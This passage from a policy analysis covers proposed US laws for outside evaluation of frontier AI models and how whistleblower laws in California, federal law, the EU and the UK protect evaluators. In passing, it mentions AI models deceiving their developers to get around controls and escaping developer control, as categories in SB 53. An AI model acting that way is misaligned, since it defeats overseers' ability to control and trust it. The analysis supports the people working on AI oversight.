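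The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, nevertheless called the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. It liked that the bill leaves detailed technical standards to the verifiers, who can update their methods as models change. To get a licence, a verifier would have to propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them current.

The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have up to a year from the date of the first licence to hire a verifier. Even if the department issued that licence on the day it finished the rules, the deadline could fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

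### What would happen to state laws?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, so the clause may affect existing laws despite the word "new".

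Losing the Illinois audit would matter little if a very similar federal audit replaced it. The greater loss would be states' ability to try anything stronger. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had made a similar objection to the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. Bullock considered that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping ban on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

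Technology companies want a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which don't involve outside evaluation. Small businesses would rarely have to pay for a frontier audit, because the laws exempt them.

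On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, known as floor preemption, which would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal one. States could go further, but it may be hard to decide which law is more protective. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years could owe an audit in Illinois but would spend too little to need the federal one. A company with $300 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over the same period could need the federal audit but would have too little revenue to owe one in Illinois.

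By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead with her version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

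Unfinished bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that three panellists at a 1 December debate, including Schruers, doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### A government review before release

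The American AI Security Act would make the government the evaluator. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, and it went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would test for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

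The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by working too slowly.

Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument is strong for weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is classified. It is weaker for the risk that a model might deceive its developer, because METR and Apollo Research have specialised in such problems for years. Like other tests done just before release, the government review would also come too late to prevent harm during internal use, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

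### Britain's institute without legal powers

AISI is part of the British government, but no statute lets it demand a model, enter a developer's offices or delay a release. It works through agreements with companies, which have included access to unreleased models and versions with their cyber safeguards switched off. It can also test models that are already public, publish its methods and results, and warn other parts of government about what it finds.

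Developers have reasons to cooperate with AISI. It has expertise that few private evaluators can match, and refusing to work with a government would attract attention. But AISI cannot insist on more time or deeper access, even when it gets less than a week to test a model, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Commission has stronger legal powers but a much shorter record of testing frontier models.

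### How much could an audit establish?

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit can give. The separate AL1–AL3 scale grades an evaluator's access to a model.

| Level | What the audit can support | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice |
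| AAL-2 | A broader judgement about the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller examination of the company's systems and processes, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would probably come closest to AAL-2, since they could examine unredacted records, systems and internal models, and speak to staff. The Illinois audit is harder to place. It also covers the whole company, but an auditor could be certain that a developer followed its procedures without knowing whether they were good enough. None of the laws or bills could provide AAL-4, so an auditor could still miss a dangerous model that a company was determined to hide.

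An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A yearly audit can still show whether a company has sound habits, but it is much less informative about a model the company finished after the audit.

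### Should outside evaluation be compulsory?

Voluntary agreements have so far given evaluators the deepest access. METR's staff at Anthropic can see more than any American law would entitle them to, and the two sides arranged this within weeks. Voluntary terms are also easier to change when a method stops working. If Congress had written METR's time horizon into law in January 2026, companies would still have had to report it that summer, when METR no longer considered it reliable for the best models.

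Schruers also argued in the December debate that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against what standard. Otherwise, a mandate could produce a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. There is also a shortage of people to do the work, so a sudden legal demand could draw in firms with little experience of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues want far more auditing but worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise.

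The main weakness of voluntary evaluation is that the developers who most need scrutiny can refuse it. Even willing companies gave outsiders little special access for more than a year after METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. A careful developer that waits for an outside test may lose ground to a rival that skips it, whereas a legal duty to test would delay both.

Uncertainty about methods is a good reason to keep specific tests out of legislation, but a weaker reason to let developers refuse access altogether. The EU's Code and the FRONTIER Act both leave the choice of tests largely open. The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve, though a later start date, like the one in Illinois, gives the field some time to grow.

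Requiring outside evaluation would not by itself make evaluators independent. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said lawmakers were considering compulsory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. His earlier AI safety bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

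Illinois forbids making an auditor's payment depend on its findings, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary a similar power over verifiers. Under either system, a lenient evaluator would risk losing its approval, although a developer could still look for the most lenient evaluator that remained approved.

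## Which whistleblower laws protect an evaluator today?

Whether a whistleblower law helps someone depends on whom it protects, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and whose retaliation it forbids. The last condition is the hardest for evaluators to meet, because most whistleblower laws are employment laws that forbid employers from punishing their own workers. A METR researcher who finds something alarming at OpenAI has little reason to fear METR, but OpenAI could sue for breach of contract or decline to work with METR again, even though it cannot fire the researcher.

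### Whom does California's SB 53 protect?

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers, or using a contract to prevent the report. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

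Even within a developer, it is unclear whom SB 53 protects. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Courts may have to decide which reading applies.

The definition probably doesn't cover METR researchers. Taken alone, it could, because they are employees who assess this kind of risk and it doesn't say that the developer must be their employer. But the rest of the chapter suggests that it must be. For example, developers must notify all covered employees of their rights, and it would be odd to make OpenAI do this for another organisation's staff.

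The law's history supports the same conclusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis of 11 September 2025, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, that recent amendments had removed contractors from the definition, so the law did not protect third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors". LawAI also concludes that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation. A court would very probably agree, whether the evaluator was an unpaid nonprofit like METR or a paid company like Faculty.

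A contractor whom the developer hires directly has a better chance of protection. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are really employees. A red-teamer who has spent a year at one developer would have a stronger case than a virologist who tests a model for two days.

### Did earlier drafts cover evaluators?

Earlier drafts did cover contractors, though not always in a way that would have helped an evaluator's staff. The 27 February 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they were involved in assessing or managing the risk. Including unpaid advisers might have covered METR's staff, since METR takes no money from developers.

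However, the draft defined a contractor as a firm and its responsible managing officer, along with any managers whom the state found personally responsible for deliberately breaking the law. This definition seems meant to identify people to penalise rather than protect. It might have covered an evaluation company and its managing officer but not a junior researcher who found a danger.

The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's 2 September version, still described protections for "employees and contractors". The amendments of 5 September removed contractors, which ended the bill's protection for auditors. Recent amendments had also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

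San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* examined why late amendments removed contractors from the bill's protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said the companies had worried that insiders might expose trade secrets and that too many people could take unfair advantage of the protections. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the amendments. The public record does not show who asked for the change.

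The final law is broader than the February draft in one respect. The draft covered only dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that threshold to more than 50.

### What may a covered employee report, and to whom?

SB 53 protects reports of two things. The first is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

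- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out some dangers that evaluators look for. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however large. An employee who learned that a model could help a criminal gang shut down dozens of hospitals might therefore have no protection for reporting this, even if hundreds of patients could die. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

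The law protects covered employees who report a future danger, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe in it. San Francisco Public Press was therefore too harsh when it reported that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt. Most critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but the law uses that term to define whose job makes them a covered employee. The injury threshold is a harder problem, since few researchers could confidently say whether a new ability might injure 40 people or 60.

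A covered employee may also report a violation of SB 53's own transparency rules, without having to estimate deaths. A developer breaks these rules if it ignores its published safety framework, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Other employees can report these violations too, because an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to a government agency.

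The older law protects employees who disclose that a developer broke the law, for example by skipping a required report or making a false statement. It doesn't cover serious dangers that a developer creates without breaking any law, though trade groups opposed to the new rules argued that it was already enough for AI. It might also protect a METR employee in California who reported a violation by OpenAI, but only against punishment by METR.

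Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, and nothing in the law expressly protects someone who goes to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

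SB 53's list of channels for protected reports also omits outside evaluators. Even if the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 were covered employees, the law would not have protected them for telling METR about a danger. It could have protected a warning to their own managers. To use SB 53, Tomek Korbak would have to show that the warning he blames for his dismissal met the law's conditions and contributed to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have fired him anyway.

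Anyone, including an evaluator, can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Reporting this way would not protect an evaluator from being sued or losing access.

The fines are also small. According to LawAI, California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. That is less than 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue. An employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat, because a court can order the developer to pay damages and legal fees.

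LawAI found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply. More companies have probably crossed that threshold since then, but these rules would not cover a report about a developer below it.

New York relies on its existing labour law, which LawAI describes as broader than California's. It covers contractors, and can protect someone who reports a danger to even one person. This helps an individual whom a developer hires in New York, but it does much less for METR's staff because the developer has not hired them.

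### Federal protection for government evaluators

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers employees of most federal agencies, including the Department of Commerce, where CAISI's staff work. It protects them when they report illegal conduct, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal or threaten more than 50 people, so a CAISI employee could report a dangerous model even if the danger falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

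The Act protects CAISI's staff from retaliation by their own agency, such as a demotion for warning that CAISI was ignoring a dangerous result. It would not stop a developer from ending its voluntary testing agreement. A federal employee who publishes classified information loses the Act's protection, and another federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation. Staff are much safer taking their concerns to the department's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal workers.

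METR's staff fall outside the Act because METR is a private organisation. A separate federal law protects employees of government contractors and grant recipients, so it could cover an evaluator whose work the government funds. It would not normally apply when METR tests a model under an unpaid agreement with the developer.

Moving tests to another agency could also change the evaluators' rights. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover the NSA, which would review models under the American AI Security Act. NSA employees have separate protections for intelligence staff, which mainly cover reports made through official channels.

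### What does the trade-secret immunity give an outsider?

For METR's staff in the United States, the most useful protection may come from trade-secret law. Under section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, an individual is immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal.

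The immunity applies to any "individual", so a METR researcher does not have to be the developer's employee to qualify. It covers criminal and civil liability under state and federal trade-secret law. *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* (Wallerstein and Stabile) reports a ruling that applied it to a state-law claim.

Suppose OpenAI's published framework promised a biological-weapons test for every new model, and a METR researcher found records showing the company had skipped one. Because SB 53 makes the framework binding, the researcher could send the records in confidence to California's Attorney General, and the immunity should defeat a trade-secret claim. The new legal duties SB 53 places on developers therefore give evaluators some indirect help, even though its whistleblower rules don't cover them.

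If OpenAI ran the test and followed every rule, but the researcher still thought the model was far too dangerous to use, the immunity would not apply, because it requires a suspected violation of law. This is a serious gap for people whose job is to find new dangers, because lawmakers may not have thought of those dangers yet.

The immunity also leaves several other problems:

- **Breach of contract.** The immunity covers trade-secret law, and a claim that the researcher broke an NDA is a different kind of claim. A judge might refuse to enforce an NDA that hid illegal conduct from the authorities, but an evaluator cannot count on that in advance.
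- **The organisation.** The text protects "an individual". Whether METR itself could rely on the immunity is unsettled, so a developer might sue the organisation instead of the researcher.
- **Foreign governments.** The officials must be American. A report to the UK's AI Security Institute or the European Commission would not meet the condition.
- **Loss of access.** The immunity is a defence against liability. It does not prevent a developer from excluding the evaluator from its next model.

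How the researcher got the information also matters. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* notes that the immunity does not excuse illegal acts such as breaking into a computer system. An embedded evaluator should therefore avoid opening restricted files in search of proof.

In the first case in which a court granted the immunity, a dismissed manager had shared company secrets with her lawyer under a court order (Grimes, *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*). The case is therefore a weak guide to what would happen if an evaluator volunteered information to an official.

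### The European Union's broader rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive sets minimum standards that each member state puts into its own law, so the details vary between countries.

Article 4 of the directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. It lists employees, civil servants, the self-employed, volunteers, and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. If Anthropic pays Faculty to test a model, Faculty's staff fit this description. So does someone a developer hires as an independent expert.

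METR is harder to classify because it accepts no payment. The directive does not define "contractor" or "supplier". METR could argue that it qualifies as either because it has a written agreement with the developer and provides a service, even without payment. A developer could reply that a supplier sells something, while METR is an independent critic it has agreed to let in. METR's staff do not look much like volunteers either, because METR pays them.

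But they may not need to win that argument, because METR employs them and Article 5 of the directive covers information about breaches in another organisation with which a person has contact through their work. That seems to describe an embedded evaluator well, whoever pays for the evaluation. On this reading METR's researchers would probably qualify, but the question will stay unsettled until courts consider a case like theirs.

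The protection would be much stronger than anything California offers. A researcher who reasonably believes that a report is necessary to reveal a breach, and who follows the directive's reporting rules, is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The directive also treats the early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation and protects organisations connected with the person who reports. A developer that cancelled an evaluation halfway through because of a report could therefore be breaking the law. Retaliation would be harder to prove if the developer simply never offered METR another evaluation.

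Researchers can report inside an organisation or go directly to the authorities. They can also go public in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act.

The directive covers breaches of law, not every danger. This limit matters less in Europe than in America because the AI Act imposes duties on systemic risk, so ignoring a serious danger could itself be a breach.

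Geography is the biggest obstacle to relying on European whistleblower law, and it is unsettled how far the law's protection reaches outside the EU. METR and most of the developers it works with are based in California. An American researcher who found a problem while working in San Francisco and was sued there could not count on an American judge to apply a European country's whistleblower law, even if the model was also sold in Europe.

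### Britain's "workers" and civil servants

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects whistleblowers who are "workers", meaning employees or people who have agreed by contract to do work personally for another party. People who run their own business and treat the other party as a client generally fall outside this definition. An expert who works regularly for one developer under its direction might qualify, but a consultant with a dozen clients probably would not. The Act defines "worker" more broadly for some agency workers and similar cases, so protection can depend on who set the terms of the work.

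British law covers a wide range of disclosures by workers. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a danger to any individual's health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal, and it can arise outside Britain. An Apollo Research employee in London could therefore make a protected disclosure about a model OpenAI was training in California.

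The Act would stop Apollo from dismissing or mistreating this employee, but again it would not cover retaliation by OpenAI, which is not the employer. The Act also cancels any part of an agreement between a worker and their employer that forbids a protected disclosure. That would help against a gag clause in the employee's contract with Apollo, but not against one in Apollo's contract with OpenAI. It would probably not cover a separate NDA between the employee and OpenAI either.

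The AI Security Institute's staff are civil servants, and the Act protects them much as it protects workers in private companies. A manager could not lawfully punish one of them for properly reporting that the institute had ignored a dangerous result. But this protection does not apply if the disclosure is a crime. This could matter when tests involve weapons or hostile states, because the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence to disclose some information about security and defence without permission.

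Like CAISI's employees, the institute's staff have no protection against a developer that responds to unfavorable results by withholding its next model. They would probably be more likely to lose access to models than to lose their jobs.

### Five people who find the same danger

The table shows how these laws would apply if each of five people found evidence of a serious danger at a frontier developer and reported it to the appropriate authority. "Own employer" means the law would forbid retaliation by the person's employer but not by the developer. The trade-secret immunity applies only if the person also suspects a violation of law.

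| Person | California | US federal law | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of an unpaid nonprofit partner, such as METR | Not under SB 53; own employer, for reports of illegal conduct | Trade-secret immunity | Probably protected, but unsettled | Own employer |
| Staff of a paid firm, such as Faculty | Not under SB 53; own employer, for reports of illegal conduct | Trade-secret immunity | Protected as a contractor's staff | Own employer |
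| Individual contractor hired by the developer | Unsettled; protected only if legally an employee | Trade-secret immunity | Protected as self-employed | Depends on whether they count as a "worker" |
| Government evaluator | Not under SB 53 | CAISI staff: own agency | Member states' civil servants: protected | AI Security Institute staff: own employer |
| Uninvited researcher testing a public model | Not under SB 53; can report an incident as a member of the public | Trade-secret immunity, though they rarely hold secrets | Unsettled; depends on a link to their work | Own employer, if they have one |

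## Should a whistleblower law cover evaluators, and how?

American law gives evaluators' staff very little protection against a developer. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first federal whistleblower law written for the AI industry, but its current wording would add little to that protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it as S.1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House companion, H.R.3460, reproduced on congress.wiki, defines "employer" in the same way.

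The campaign for such a law began with developers' own employees. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

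### What the bill would protect

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike California's SB 53, it does not require them to work on safety. They could report any of three things, as long as they reasonably believed they had found one:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
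- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

An employee would not have to estimate whether more than 50 people might die or be seriously injured, as SB 53 requires for reports of catastrophic risk. But the phrase "appropriately respond" creates a different difficulty, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete it. They argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They wrote the analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

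Evaluators would find this requirement especially hard to meet, because a researcher who tests a model learns what it can do but may never learn how the company's managers responded.

The bill protects reports to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who took a concern only to METR would have no protection. Evaluators who report to CAISI, their natural contact in the US government, might not be protected either. CAISI belongs to NIST, which sets standards but does not regulate AI companies, so a court might decide that it is not a "regulatory agency".

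A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. They would have to show that their report contributed to the employer's action. A successful whistleblower would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. An employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the whistleblower into arbitration first.

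### Where the bill stands

The bill has stalled despite bipartisan support. It went to the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups sent the chairman, Bill Cassidy, a letter backing it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

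Supporters could still try to attach the whistleblower bill to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were negotiating over what else to add to the defence bill, including limits on chip exports. If the whistleblower bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and that would be a good time to change whom it covers.

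Other bills cover different groups of people. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and an early draft of SB 53 would both have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who assessed a model's risks. In 2026 the US Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which would close loopholes in the protection of federal contractors' staff, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The act could help an evaluator working under a government contract, but not one working under an unpaid agreement with a developer.

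### Why the bill misses evaluators

S.1792 defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual in exchange for work. METR pays its researchers, so the bill would bar METR from punishing them for a protected report. OpenAI does not pay them, so the bill would probably not stop OpenAI from retaliating against them. A virologist whom OpenAI hired directly as a contractor would have much stronger protection.

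Even if a developer paid an evaluation company, the company's staff would still have no direct contract with the developer. Anthropic, for example, pays Faculty, and Faculty pays the researchers. Gitau and colleagues point out that such researchers may nevertheless see a developer reporting results selectively or designing a test that understates a model's abilities.

An evaluator deciding whether to report a danger could not safely rely on a lawyer stretching the definition. The lawyer could argue that OpenAI is an employer in the ordinary sense, because it pays many other covered individuals, and that the bill forbids employers to retaliate "directly or indirectly". But the retaliation must affect the terms of a person's employment or contract work, and if OpenAI cancelled METR's access, the researcher might keep the same job at the same salary.

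Gitau and colleagues suggest three amendments to the bill's coverage, which Congress could adopt separately or together:

- Replace "individual" with "person", following the False Claims Act, so that an organisation could qualify as well as its staff.
- Cover anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or related safety information, under a written agreement.
- Let these people go directly to a federal court if a complaint to the Labor Secretary would not suit their situation.

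They would also widen the definition of "employer" to include any entity that can use a written contract to influence a covered person's work for the developer, whether or not anyone is paid. This may be the most important change, because protecting evaluators would achieve little if the law did not also forbid the developer from retaliating.

The amendment on access could cover thousands of people who have nothing to do with safety testing, because companies often give business customers early access to unreleased products under written agreements. Congress could limit it to people given access to assess a model or the developer's safety practices. The phrase "work for the developer" is also awkward for a nonprofit whose value depends on its independence, and OpenAI could argue that METR works on OpenAI's models but not for OpenAI. "Work on the developer's systems" would avoid that dispute.

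### An invented case

Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit tests whether an unreleased model can help with biological weapons. The nonprofit has a written agreement with the developer that includes an NDA but no payment. The model crosses the agreed danger threshold in three of ten tests. The researcher later sees a letter from the developer to a federal regulator that gives only the other seven results and describes them as the full set. She reports this to the US Attorney General.

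Her report would probably qualify under the bill as it stands. Deliberately misleading a federal agency can be a crime, so she could reasonably believe that the developer had violated federal law. If the letter had gone to a California agency instead, the developer might have violated only state law, which the bill does not cover. She would then have to show that she reasonably believed the developer had failed to respond appropriately to a danger. To avoid such gaps, Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws too.

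The developer finds out about the report, and several things could follow:

| Response to the report | Bill as written | With the coverage amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit fires the researcher | She is protected | She is protected |
| The developer sues the researcher | Probably no protection | Protection if the court treats the lawsuit as retaliation |
| The developer sues the nonprofit | No protection | Uncertain if the researcher reported alone |
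| The developer cancels the nonprofit's access | No protection | Uncertain, for the same reason and because no job is lost |

If the researcher earned $150,000 a year and was out of work for eight months, she would have lost $100,000. The nonprofit would owe her twice that, $200,000, plus interest, and would have to take her back. The payment would be a serious cost for a small organisation that may have fired her only because it feared the developer. The developer would owe nothing under the bill as written.

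Even with the amendments, the nonprofit itself might not be protected. The bill forbids retaliation against a covered individual for that individual's own actions. Changing "individual" to "person" would let the nonprofit qualify, but if the researcher acted without telling her managers, the nonprofit would not have reported anything. The developer could argue that it had punished the organisation for someone else's report, which the bill does not forbid.

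Gitau and colleagues separately propose protecting people who help someone else make a report. That would cover a nonprofit whose lawyer advised the researcher, but not one that learned about her report afterwards. It would be simpler to forbid a developer from retaliating against an organisation for a protected report by its staff. Otherwise, the organisation would have a strong reason to discourage its researchers from reporting anything on their own.

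### Do the precedents fit?

Congress has already protected some people who report on organisations they don't work for. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the US Code, one of the precedents Gitau and colleagues cite, protects employees of federal contractors and grantees. A contractor may not punish an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, even at a federal official's request, unless the request is a binding order that the official has the authority to give. A similar rule would help if a developer quietly asked METR to remove a difficult researcher.

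However, section 4712 provides remedies against the contractor, the worker's own employer. An equivalent law for evaluators would make METR liable for giving in to OpenAI's request. That might encourage METR to refuse, but it would not stop OpenAI from ending the partnership in response.

*Lawson v. FMR LLC*, a 2014 Supreme Court case, has the same limitation. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed and advised Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds had no employees but were subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal to protect investors from fraud. Lawson and Zang said their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns about the funds. The companies replied that the Act protected only employees of public companies. The Court held 6–3 that the Act also protected employees of a public company's private contractors.

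*Lawson* supports protecting people who work for outside organisations, but it does not supply a remedy against the client. The majority noted that the forms of retaliation listed in the Act, such as firing, demoting and suspending someone, are things that employers normally do to their own workers. S.1792 has a very similar list, so a judge who followed *Lawson* could conclude that the bill restrains METR but not OpenAI.

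The history behind *Lawson* is a better argument for the amendments. Congress knew that outside accountants and lawyers had been well placed to notice Enron's fraud, and that fear of retaliation had discouraged them from reporting it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron. A developer that wanted to get rid of a METR researcher could put the same kind of pressure on METR, without firing anyone itself.

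It also took years to settle whom the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote its whistleblower provision, complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, according to Gitau and colleagues. Many of those whistleblowers had worked for private subsidiaries of public companies. Congress amended the law to cover subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court did not settle whether it covered contractors until 2014, 12 years after the law passed. Frontier models change too quickly for evaluators to wait that long for a court to clarify who counts as an employer.

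### What remedy fits when access is lost?

Employment remedies work badly for an evaluator the developer never employed. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, so double its lost pay from a cancelled evaluation would be zero. The 180-day wait before a lawsuit would be more than four times as long as Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI. By the time a court heard the case, the developer might have released the model and replaced it.

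The amendment that lets evaluators go directly to court would save some of that time. Gitau and colleagues also propose temporary court orders, based on a California law that lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask for one when there is reasonable cause to believe someone is breaking the law. A court could then order the developer to let an evaluator finish its work under an existing agreement while the case continued. But the developer's engineers might still answer questions slowly, and a court would find it hard to supervise a scientific collaboration between opposing parties in a lawsuit.

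Financial penalties would be easier to enforce. A court could award the nonprofit the cost of the work it had to abandon, although this might be small. Gitau and colleagues would let the Labor Secretary fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $200 million, compared with $10,000 under California's rules on retaliation. The evaluator would not receive the fine, but a developer would have a much stronger reason not to retaliate.

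An evaluator that the developer does not invite back is much harder to help. No evaluator has a right to test the next model, and a developer can have many legitimate reasons to choose a different evaluator. Gitau and colleagues propose a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. If this applied to renewals, a developer might have to justify an ordinary decision to end a six-week pilot on schedule. It could also avoid the presumption by waiting more than 90 days to decline a renewal.

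A whistleblower law is therefore better suited to protecting an existing agreement than to guaranteeing a new one. If Congress wants evaluators to have continuing access, it would do better to require developers to work with them, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest companies.

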